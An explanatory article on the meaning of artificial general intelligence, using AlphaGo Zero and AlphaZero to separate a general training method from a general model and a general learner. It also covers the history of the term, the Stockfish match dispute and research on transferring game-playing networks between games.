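# General AI: what the term means, and what one program learning Go and chess shows about it

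## Narrow systems, general systems and three things that can be general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of problems. Most AI systems since the 1950s have handled only one problem or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess, reading handwriting or translating. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, defines AGI by contrast with these narrow systems. A narrow system does well at the task it was built for but cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks, while an AGI would be able to apply what it learned on one kind of problem to another. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies as AGI. Researchers also disagree about the definition. Some base it on what a system can do, and others on how well it learns.

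People often cite a game program from DeepMind, Google's AI company, as an example of general AI. As the story goes, the program mastered the board game Go and then learned chess within hours. How good an example it is depends on what was general about the program, and explaining that requires a few terms.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modeled on brain cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes a number on. A large network has billions of weights, which hold everything it has learned.

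Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network receives an example and produces an output, then an algorithm measures how wrong the output is and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, errors become rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers of an image-recognition network come to detect edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without a programmer having to define an edge.

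When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the result is a trained model. This model is distinct from the training method, which is the procedure that produced it. Developers can run the same method again on different material, starting from new random weights, and get a different model that shares only the method with the first. This is called training from scratch. They can also continue training an existing model on new material, which is called fine-tuning.

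Training needs examples, and for games a program can generate its own. In self-play, a network plays against copies of itself. At first both sides move more or less at random. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the winner's choices more likely, so the next games are against a slightly better opponent. This repeats for as long as the computing budget lasts. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes such methods as teaching themselves which examples to learn from. Self-play needs no human games, but it does need rules that a computer can follow and a clear result at the end. Chess and Go have both, unlike most real-world tasks.

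A task, in this field, is a job with some way of scoring how well a system did it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, usually with known right answers, so that different systems can sit the same test. (For chess and Go, researchers mostly skip the benchmark and have programs play matches.) Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, writes the usual overall score as

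Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M is the set of problems, μ is one problem from the set, R is the system's score on that problem, E is the expected value, since results can vary from run to run, and p is the problem's weight. The formula is a weighted average, so any number for how "general" a system is depends on M and p, and so on someone's choice of which problems count and how much.

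### One task, or many

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a narrow system. Plaat describes its design, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each resulting position is. No part of Deep Blue was useful outside chess.

This strikes people as odd, because a human who plays chess that well is obviously clever in other ways too. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why chess skill is evidence of broader ability in people but not in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some broader ability to learn it, and can use that ability for other things. A chess program can instead get its skill from engineers who did the thinking in advance. Hernández-Orallo even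 says that it was the research team, helped by a powerful computer, that defeated Kasparov.

The obvious way to handle more than one task is to bundle several narrow programs together. Hernández-Orallo calls this the "big switch". A robot looks at the table, works out whether it is facing a chess board or a game of bridge, and starts the matching program. This robot is one system that solves more than one problem, but few people would call it general, because covering several tasks is easy when the designer knows them beforehand. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under 1,000 lines that applied the big-switch principle to kinds of IQ question they had already seen. It averaged about 96 across twelve IQ tests, which is within the normal human range, but Sanghi and Dowe insisted that it was not intelligent.

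### A course, a cook and an apprentice

So "one system that solves many problems" is too loose a description to be very useful. The word "general" can describe at least three different things, which a kitchen can illustrate.

A cookery school could teach every student the same way, by having them cook a dish, let a judge taste it, change something and cook it again. This method is general because it works for any dish with a judge who can tell good from bad. But a beginner trained this way on sushi becomes only a sushi cook, and a different beginner trained on pastry becomes only a pastry cook, who gains nothing from the sushi cook's training. A cook who has spent ten years on every station of a hotel kitchen is general in another way, because one person can cook many cuisines on request. A third thing that can be general is the ability to learn. An apprentice with this ability could start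 on Monday in a kitchen whose cuisine is unknown to the school, unable to cook any of it, and be making decent plates by Friday.

The course corresponds to a training method, the hotel cook to a trained model and the apprentice to a learner. (The comparison breaks in one place. Even a raw beginner arrives with hands, a palate and a lifetime of eating, and a network with random weights has nothing of the sort.)

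A training method is general if it works on many tasks, one at a time. Self-play is a good candidate, since in principle it will run on any two-player game with clear rules and a winner. Even before neural networks took over, one design could serve several games. Plaat worked on programs for chess, checkers and Othello that all used search-and-evaluate. But looking ahead through every move did poorly at Go, where sampling moves at random worked much better.

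A trained model is general if it can do many tasks with one set of weights. The models behind today's chatbots are the clearest example. The same weights can hold conversations in many languages, write computer code and solve exam-style problems in mathematics and science. Developers get this breadth by first training the model on an enormous range of material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product and the model are different things, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access, while GPT-5 is a single model. Some of the product's breadth could therefore come from this combination.

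A learner is general if it can learn tasks that nobody prepared it for. Chollet distinguishes systems that can handle situations new to them from systems that can also handle situations new to their developers. The distinction matters because a developer who knows what is coming can build in the answer, as Sanghi and Dowe did. Some competitions try to prevent this. In the General Game Playing contest, which has run since 2005, programs receive the rules of a game only when play begins, so specialising in one game is difficult. Yet Hernández-Orallo thought that many strong entrants would be helpless at the old video games that other researchers use as a test, and that programs that play those games would be just as helpless in the contest. Learning unfamiliar board games is more general than playing chess, but it is still a fairly small part of what a system could learn.

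One of these kinds of generality doesn't guarantee the others. A general method may produce models that are all narrow. A model that can do a thousand tasks because its training covered them all may be poor at learning another. A very good learner may be able to do very little at first. A lot of confusion about general AI comes from treating evidence of one kind of generality as evidence of another.

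### Where the aim and the name came from

The ambition to build a general system is nearly as old as AI research. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the first version of their General Problem Solver in 1957 and presented it to an international computing congress in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). The program treated a problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps, and it set smaller goals along the way.

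Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963) shows how general the program was in practice, because it lists how much computer memory each part occupied. A core of about 4,700 words (a word is the machine's basic unit of storage) dealt only with goals, objects and operations in the abstract. A programmer had to write a separate part for each type of problem: about 2,100 words for symbolic logic, and 900 for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. That version had only those two problem-specific parts and worked with one at a time. So the procedure was general, but people supplied the rest by hand.

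John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the attempt was a useful failure. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1986 for a lecture he had given in 1971, he objected that most problems don't take the form of transforming expressions, and that most of the knowledge they require can't be expressed as rules for transforming them. He credited the program with being the first to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the subject matter. He also complained that a small addition to the idea behind an AI program often meant rewriting the whole program, and he judged the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

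McCarthy defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Hernández-Orallo deliberately went further and proposed making machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. His definition describes the whole field in terms of the general learner. Chollet quotes it as a paraphrase of McCarthy, and people often attribute it to McCarthy, but the wording and the emphasis on unprepared tasks are Hernández-Orallo's.

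The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came later and was introduced twice. In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper mostly about the danger of a new arms race, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud meant systems, conscious or not, that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any part of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle.

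The term became popular through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rather than through the paper. He tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less, and began using it widely. Someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use to him only some years later.

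Goertzel had reservations about the word "general", since no real system will ever be good at everything. The related "no free lunch" theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, no method does better on average than any other. Hernández-Orallo replies that the problems people actually face are nothing like a random sample of all possible ones, so one method can do better than another on those problems. Both his point and Goertzel's allow us to call one system more general than another, which is all Goertzel wanted from the word.

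Much of the appeal of the story about Go and chess comes from an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, at least a decade earlier than experts had expected. Talk of general AI soon followed. But the popular version of the story treats two later programs as one. AlphaGo Zero only ever played Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, using the same training method without carrying over any weights.

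## One training method, three games: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind first trained the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. In October 2017 the company introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that skipped the first stage. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, given only the rules, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

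AlphaZero followed in December 2017. It chooses moves and learns in nearly the same way as AlphaGo Zero, but its training method leaves out the parts that worked only for Go.

### A network and a search

Each program has a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position, written s, and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights. The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one per move, that gives a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The second, v, is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's input is a stack of grids the size of the board, each marking one kind of fact about the position, such as where the opponent's stones are. The layers then pass 3×3 pattern detectors across the grids, a design that comes from image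 recognition.

AlphaGo Zero's network plays much worse without search. Silver and colleagues had the network play its top-rated move every time without looking ahead, and measured its strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It scored 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185.

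The search method is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the program keeps a count of visits, N(s, a), an average value, Q(s, a), and the network's probability for the move, P(s, a). A simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest Q + U, where

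U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the path reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it. The program then goes back along the path, adds one to N for each move on it, and works the new value into each Q. (It flips the sign for the opponent's moves, since a good position for one side is a bad one for the other.)

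Suppose, for example, that a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 1. Of the nine simulations so far, six went through A, with an average value of 0.1, two through B, with an average of 0.2, and one through C, with a value of −0.3. The square root of nine is 3, so U is 0.5 × 3 / 7 = 0.21 for A and 0.3 for both B and C. Adding Q gives 0.31 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the tenth simulation goes through B. If the network values the position it finds there at 0.5, B's average rises to 0.3, and the eleventh simulation goes through B as well.

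The formula gives the network's guess a lot of weight early on and less as the number of visits grows. The search keeps returning to moves that lead to good positions, while a neglected move's bonus slowly increases until the search tries it again.

After a set number of simulations, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training, the program counts the visits to each move. Say A has 160, B has 560 and C has 80. Dividing by 800 gives the search probabilities, π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The network alone had given A the highest probability, but the search gives B the highest. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to those from the search.

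### Self-play, the loss and one update by hand

In self-play the same network and search play both sides. For the first 30 moves the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, so that games differ, and after that it plays the most-visited move. At the start of each search it also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search occasionally tries even moves the network rates very low. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules, setting z to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw. It stores every position together with its π and z.

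The training algorithm then draws batches of stored positions from recent games and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result, z, and the network's prediction, v.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with those of the search, π. The expression π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the minus sign makes the term positive. The term is smallest when p equals π, and it grows quickly if the network gives a very low probability to a move with a high search probability.

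The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant c, which is 0.0001 in both programs. This term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit accidental features of the games it was trained on.

To see an update happen, imagine a toy network with only four weights, which has to handle only the position above. Three of the weights produce the move probabilities: the program raises e to the power of each and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The fourth weight simply is v. With the weights at −0.693, −1.204, −1.609 and 0.2, the network returns p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.2, so it rates the position as slightly favourable. The search gave π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the player whose turn it was went on to win, so z = 1. The loss is then:

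- (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 for the result
- 0.2 × 0.693 + 0.7 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 1.142 for the moves
- 0.0001 × 4.56 = 0.0005 for the size of the weights

The loss comes to 1.783. Calculus gives its slope with respect to each weight. For the three move weights the slope is p − π, which is 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. For the value weight it is 2(v − z), or −1.6. (The third term's contribution is too small to matter here.) The algorithm then subtracts from each weight its slope times the learning rate, a setting for the size of the steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are −0.723, −1.164, −1.619 and 0.36.

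The network now returns p = (0.487, 0.314, 0.199) and v = 0.36, and the loss has fallen to 1.527. Move B has become slightly more likely, and the network's value estimate for the position has risen. A real network has far more weights and uses the same ones for every position, so an adjustment that helps in one position also changes the output in others. AlphaZero's training averaged over 4,096 positions at each step and took 700,000 steps.

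The next games use the improved weights. A better first guess makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network a better target.

AlphaGo Zero first trained this way for three days. After three hours it played like a human beginner, grabbing as many stones as it could. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and influence. It was slow to learn "ladders", a simple capturing sequence that people learn in their first lessons. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had won all 60 of its online games against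 top professionals.

### From one game to three

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives a short list of the knowledge of Go that someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game: the rules, the scoring, the 19×19 grid and the symmetry of the board. DeepMind built AlphaZero by working through that list. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint released before journal review, announced the program. The reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), came out in *Science* in December 2018.

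AlphaZero differs from AlphaGo Zero in four ways. One is that it estimates the expected result of a game instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in a draw. The probability of winning was enough for AlphaGo Zero because every game of Go has a winner under the rules it used.

The second change reduced AlphaZero's training data. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn every position into eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forward and castling differs on the two sides. AlphaZero therefore did not use symmetry in any of the three games, even in Go, where it would have worked.

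The third change simplified training. AlphaGo Zero generated its self-play games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero continually updates a single network and uses its latest weights to generate self-play games.

Finally, DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically for Go. It did not tune AlphaZero separately for each game, and used the same settings for all three except the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule.

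It was not obvious that this approach would work for chess. A 3×3 pattern detector that slides across the board suits Go, where stones mostly affect their neighbours and the same rules apply everywhere. It suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row.

Chess also posed a problem for AlphaZero's search. For at least four decades the strongest chess programs had used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play from both sides and cuts off lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Programs that used AlphaZero's type of tree search had been much weaker. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggest why a neural network might change this. A network makes occasional large errors of judgement, and alpha-beta search can base its choice of move on the worst of them, while AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so errors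 tend to cancel out. But Matthew Lai, who worked on the project, wrote in *Alphazero news* (2018), a discussion on a chess-programming forum, that the team wasn't sure this type of search could cope with the sharp tactics of chess until they tried it.

The table below shows what was the same for the three games and what differed. The array sizes come from the preprint. The noise, learning rates and game limits come from the published settings, which Lai copied into another page of the same forum discussion. The number of Go games comes from Yamashita (2019), *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a Go programmers' mailing list.

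| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | random | random |
| Network design and loss | same | same | same |
| Simulations per move in training | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Training steps (4,096 positions each) | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Rules built in | Go | chess | shogi |
| Possible results | win, loss | win, draw, loss | win, draw, loss |
| Longest game allowed | 722 moves | 512 moves | 512 moves |
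| Input array | 19×19×17 | 8×8×119 | 9×9×362 |
| Moves the network scores | 19×19 + 1 = 362 | 8×8×73 = 4,672 | 9×9×139 = 11,259 |
| Exploration noise (α) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate at the start | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Self-play games | 140 million | 44 million | 24 million |
| Training time | 13 days | 9 hours | 12 hours |

(That 362 appears twice is a coincidence.)

The noise setting depends on how many legal moves a typical position has. Go has the most, so it gets the smallest α, which concentrates the noise on fewer moves. For chess and shogi, the learning rate starts at 0.2 and drops to 0.02 after 100,000 steps, 0.002 after 300,000 and 0.0002 after 500,000. For Go, it starts at 0.02. The preprint gives a starting rate of 0.2 for all three games and lists the noise as the only setting that differed.

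The games differ most in their arrays. A Go position takes 17 grids, of which 16 show where each side's stones were over the last eight positions and one shows whose turn it is. A chess position takes 119 grids. Each of the last eight positions needs 14, with 12 showing where each type of piece stands for each side and two recording repetitions. The other seven hold the colour to play, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

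The format of the output also follows the rules closely. Each chess move combines one of 64 starting squares with one of 73 ways to move: 56 straight or diagonal moves, eight knight moves, and nine for the rare case in which a pawn reaches the far side and becomes something other than a queen. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

So people still wrote a separate part for each game, much as Newell had for each type of problem in the General Problem Solver. AlphaZero's part was smaller in scope. It covered the board, the legal moves and when the game is over, with no advice about good play. The exact format seems not to have mattered much. When Silver and colleagues tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, the program reached almost the same strength but trained slightly more slowly.

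### Separate networks

Both the preprint and the *Science* paper state that DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network therefore received no knowledge from the Go network, contrary to the popular story that one program moved on from Go to chess.

A trained Go network could not process a chess position without alterations, because its first layer is built for 17 grids and a chess position fills 119. The layers in between can still be copied from one network to another, as other researchers later did with different games, but DeepMind did not do this for AlphaZero. Its researchers instead carried over the network design, the search and many of the settings from Go to chess.

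DeepMind's wording probably contributed to the misunderstanding. In *AlphaZero*, a post on the company's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) introduce AlphaZero as "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master three games. A summary published with the *Science* paper is titled "One program to rule them all". Both phrases are defensible if "system" and "program" mean the training method. The post later explains that an untrained network learns each game, but someone who reads only the first paragraph could easily picture one network that plays all three. The timing adds to the confusion, because the public learned about Go in October and about chess in December.

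### What the trained networks could do

For each game, 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, generated the self-play games, and 16 second-generation TPUs trained the network. After training, AlphaZero played on a single machine with four first-generation TPUs.

In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a free program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, the main competition for chess programs. In the *Science* paper's main match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

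AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much thinking time as AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues think the network may make up for the smaller number of positions by steering the search towards the most promising lines.

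The famous "four hours" is roughly how long AlphaZero trained before it overtook Stockfish in chess, at 300,000 steps. This was measured during training by having successive versions of the network play games at one second per move. The network in the 1,000-game match had trained for the full nine hours. In shogi, AlphaZero passed Elmo after two hours, and in Go it took 30 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

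The Go result is less impressive than it sounds. AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind's post calls the strongest Go player known, but it played the version trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40. Silver and colleagues present the win as evidence that a general method can match one that used the board's symmetry to get eight times as much data. That evidence is fair but limited, because AlphaZero's Go network learned from 140 million games, about 29 times as many as its opponent.

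The Go figures also changed the most between the two versions of the paper. Yamashita noticed the jump in Go training time and number of games and asked whether it was a typo. The chess and shogi training times and game counts stayed the same.

| | Preprint (December 2017) | *Science* (December 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs training the networks | 64 | 16 |
| Go training time | 34 hours | 13 days |
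| Go self-play games | 21 million | 140 million |
| Time to pass the 2016 AlphaGo | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Chess match against Stockfish | 100 games | 1,000 games |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for stored positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

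### The argument about the Stockfish match

The lower half of that table is mostly the result of objections from chess programmers, who said when the preprint appeared that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, made the case in a statement to Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*, a collection of early reactions. The developers had worked hard on getting Stockfish to recognise the critical moments of a game and spend extra time on them, which is useless if every move gets exactly one minute. DeepMind also used a year-old version, running more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested and with far too little memory for storing the positions it had already examined. Romstad expected that many more games would have ended in draws under normal conditions. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), another critic made the same complaint about timing,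 calling the choice odd because most competitions give each player a fixed total for the whole game.

DeepMind addressed nearly all of these objections in the second match. Stockfish could manage its own time, and it ran on 44 cores, as in the championship, with 32 times the memory it had in the first match. It could also use tables of solved endgames. DeepMind ran extra matches against a newer development version from January 2018, and against a version with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero won those too, although Stockfish with the opening library won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black. According to Lai, DeepMind chose that library because Stockfish had generated it, which made it harder to accuse them of picking a bad one.

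Romstad was partly right. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, AlphaZero's share of wins fell from 28% to 15.5%, and Stockfish won some games. Counting a draw as half a point, as is usual, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%. The first match therefore seems to have exaggerated the gap, but AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program.

The hardware question is harder to settle. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained to Doggers that AlphaZero had Google's supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like a laptop. This confuses training with playing, since AlphaZero used thousands of chips only for training. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) compares each of the four chips it played on to a high-end graphics card, and notes that a card of about the same speed was on sale for $1,200. Still, four of those are a lot of computing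 power next to Stockfish's 44 ordinary cores, and no neutral machine exists for the match, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero depends on them. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues say only that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, considers the controversy more or less over, but lists hardware as a remaining doubt, along with the newly released Stockfish 10.

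The exact margin matters little to the question of generality. If AlphaZero had only equalled Stockfish, it would still have learned chess from random play with a method DeepMind had devised for Go. Romstad, despite his objections to the match, thought this adaptability opened "exciting possibilities for the future".

### How much practice fits into a few hours

Romstad also called the talk of four hours of learning "highly misleading", given the hardware used during those hours. The second match did not address this complaint.

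AlphaZero's chess network learned from about 44 million games, played at a rate of about 1,360 per second. A person who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000, roughly 300 times fewer. At a steady rate, AlphaZero would have played nearly 20 million games in the four hours it took to overtake Stockfish. The comparison with a person is rough because human players also learn from books, teachers and other people's games, which the network did not have. The network also spent only about 40 milliseconds on each move.

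AlphaZero generated its chess training games on 5,000 chips in nine hours, which is 45,000 processor-hours. One chip would have needed a little over five years. Shogi took 60,000 processor-hours, and Go, which ran for 13 days, took about 1.56 million, or close to 180 years on one chip. The training times of a few hours therefore reflect how many chips DeepMind could run at once as much as how fast the method learns.

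## Whether learning one game helps with another

AlphaZero's chess network started from random weights, so it did not benefit from the 1.56 million processor-hours that DeepMind used for Go. Starting from the Go network instead might have reduced the 45,000 processor-hours that chess took, but it might also have made no difference or made things worse. Researchers study this as transfer, the effect of what a system learned on one task (the source) on its learning or performance on another (the target).

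### How to measure transfer

An effect needs a comparison, and the usual one is a network of the same design that learns the target task from scratch. Write P₀(t) for that network's score after t hours of training on the target, and P₁(t) for the score of a network that trained on the source first. Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone, in a 2009 survey of transfer in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error, as in self-play), describe several ways to compare the two curves. Three of them are common:

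- a better start, P₁(0) − P₀(0), which is the gap before either network has trained on the target
- faster learning, which is how many fewer hours the pre-trained network needs to reach a chosen score
- a higher final level, P₁(t) − P₀(t) at the end of training

Suppose a researcher trains three copies of a network on chess and records how often each one beats a fixed opponent. One copy starts from scratch. Copy A has already learned a game similar to chess, and copy B has learned a very different one. (The numbers are invented.)

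| Hours of chess training | From scratch | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 60% | 70% | 35% |

Copy A wins 15% of its games before it has trained on chess. Using a trained model on a new task with no further training is called zero-shot transfer. Copy A then passes 40% within five hours, while the network trained from scratch takes ten, and it finishes 10 points ahead of that network, so its transfer is positive on every measure. Copy B also starts slightly ahead of the network trained from scratch, but it learns so slowly that it finishes 25 points behind, which is negative transfer. A researcher who looked only at the starting win rates would have concluded that B's earlier training helped.

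None of these measures includes the time spent on the first game. If copy A needed 20 hours to learn that game, it took nearly 25 hours in total to reach 40%, compared with 10 hours from scratch. Transfer therefore saves computing time only if someone already has the first network or can reuse it for several new games.

### Why a Go network cannot load a chess position

AlphaZero's Go network cannot play chess because its first layer cannot take a chess position as input. Each pattern detector in that layer covers a 3×3 patch of all 17 grids in a Go position, so it has 3 × 3 × 17 = 153 weights. A chess position has 119 grids, so a detector would need 1,071 weights, and the Go network has no values for the other 918.

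The Go network's output does not fit chess either, since it scores 362 moves and the chess format has 4,672. Fujita (2024) points out in *AlphaViT* that AlphaZero's last layers accept only one board size, so a network trained on 19×19 Go could not play even 9×9 Go without reprogramming.

A programmer could force the arrays to fit, for example by filling the gaps with random numbers. The harder problem is that the same part of the input can mean different things in the two games. If the third grid marks where one side's stones were a few moves ago in Go, but marks bishops in chess, the copied weights would process bishops the way they were trained to process earlier stone positions.

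### Copying weights by meaning

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs whose networks are fully convolutional, meaning that small pattern detectors slide over the board in every layer, including the one that scores moves. The network returns a grid of scores for each kind of move, and each grid is the same size as the board. Estimating who is winning requires a single number, so for that the network uses global pooling, which reduces a grid of any size to a fixed number of summary values. This flexibility doesn't seem to make the programs weaker, since networks of this kind were usually among the best when Soemers and colleagues compared designs on several board games.

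The games came from Ludii, a system that at the time held more than 500 board games, all written in one description language. Ludii works out the input and output grids from a game's rules, so the same kind of information appears in a recognisable form in different games. Many grids therefore match directly, such as those for whose turn it is or where the last move ended. For types of piece, the matching program first looks for the same name, since a rook in one chess variant is probably a rook in another. If it finds no match, it compares the pieces' written rules and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other.

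The program then copies the weights:

1. If a grid in the new game has a match in the old one, its detectors get the old grid's weights.
2. If it has no match, its weights start at random, or at zero if the network has to play without further training.
3. Grids that exist only in the old game drop out.
4. The layers in the middle of the network carry over unchanged.

The games' moves also have to be matched. Ludii treats Go and Hex as placement games, in which a move puts a piece on a point, and chess and shogi as movement games. The network needs one grid for ordinary moves in a placement game and 49 in a movement game, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distances (distances of three or more squares in the same direction count as one). When a network trained on a placement game is transferred to a movement game, the program copies the weights for the single move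 grid to all the movement grids. Almost nothing about moves carries over in the opposite direction.

Soemers and colleagues defined a correct copy of the weights by treating the old and new games as the same game written down in two ways. This is a sensible way to decide which weights go where, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights will be useful when the rules differ, so the experiments are needed to test that.

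### From small boards to large ones

The team began with variants of the same game. They chose nine board games with two to six variants each, mostly different board sizes, and trained a separate network on each variant for 20 hours, using 8 graphics processors (GPUs) and 80 ordinary processor cores. Then they moved each network to the other variants of its game and had it play 300 games against the network trained on the new variant. Both networks used 800 search simulations per move. The team then fine-tuned the transferred network on the new variant for another 20 hours and tested it again.

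A 2024 summary by Soemers, Mella and colleagues of a later version of this work, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, uses a 50% win rate after fine-tuning as the line between beneficial and negative transfer. In zero-shot play, the transferred network has had no practice at the new game while its opponent has had 20 hours, so any win rate well above 0% is some degree of success.

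These are some of the 2021 zero-shot results:

| Game | Smaller to larger board | Wins | Larger to smaller board | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 11×11 to 19×19 | 100% | 19×19 to 11×11 | 0% |
| Konane | 8×8 to 12×12 | 100% | 12×12 to 8×8 | 0% |
| Breakthrough | 8×8 to 10×10 | 77% | 10×10 to 8×8 | 0.3% |
| Gomoku | 13×13 to 19×19 | 62% | 19×19 to 13×13 | 33% |
| Yavalath | 5×5 to 8×8 | 25% | 8×8 to 5×5 | 31% |

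A Hex network that had never seen a 19×19 board won every game against one that had trained only on that size. This was partly because the opponent was weak. The network runs more slowly on a large board and games take longer, so it learns less in 20 hours than it would on a small board. With that much training time, practising on a small board and then switching worked better than practising on the large one from the start. Go beginners who start on 9×9 boards do much the same.

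Training on a smaller board first also works for chess. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) reports that a network trained on a 5×5 version of chess adapted quickly to the normal board with fine-tuning, and reached competitive strength with much less computation.

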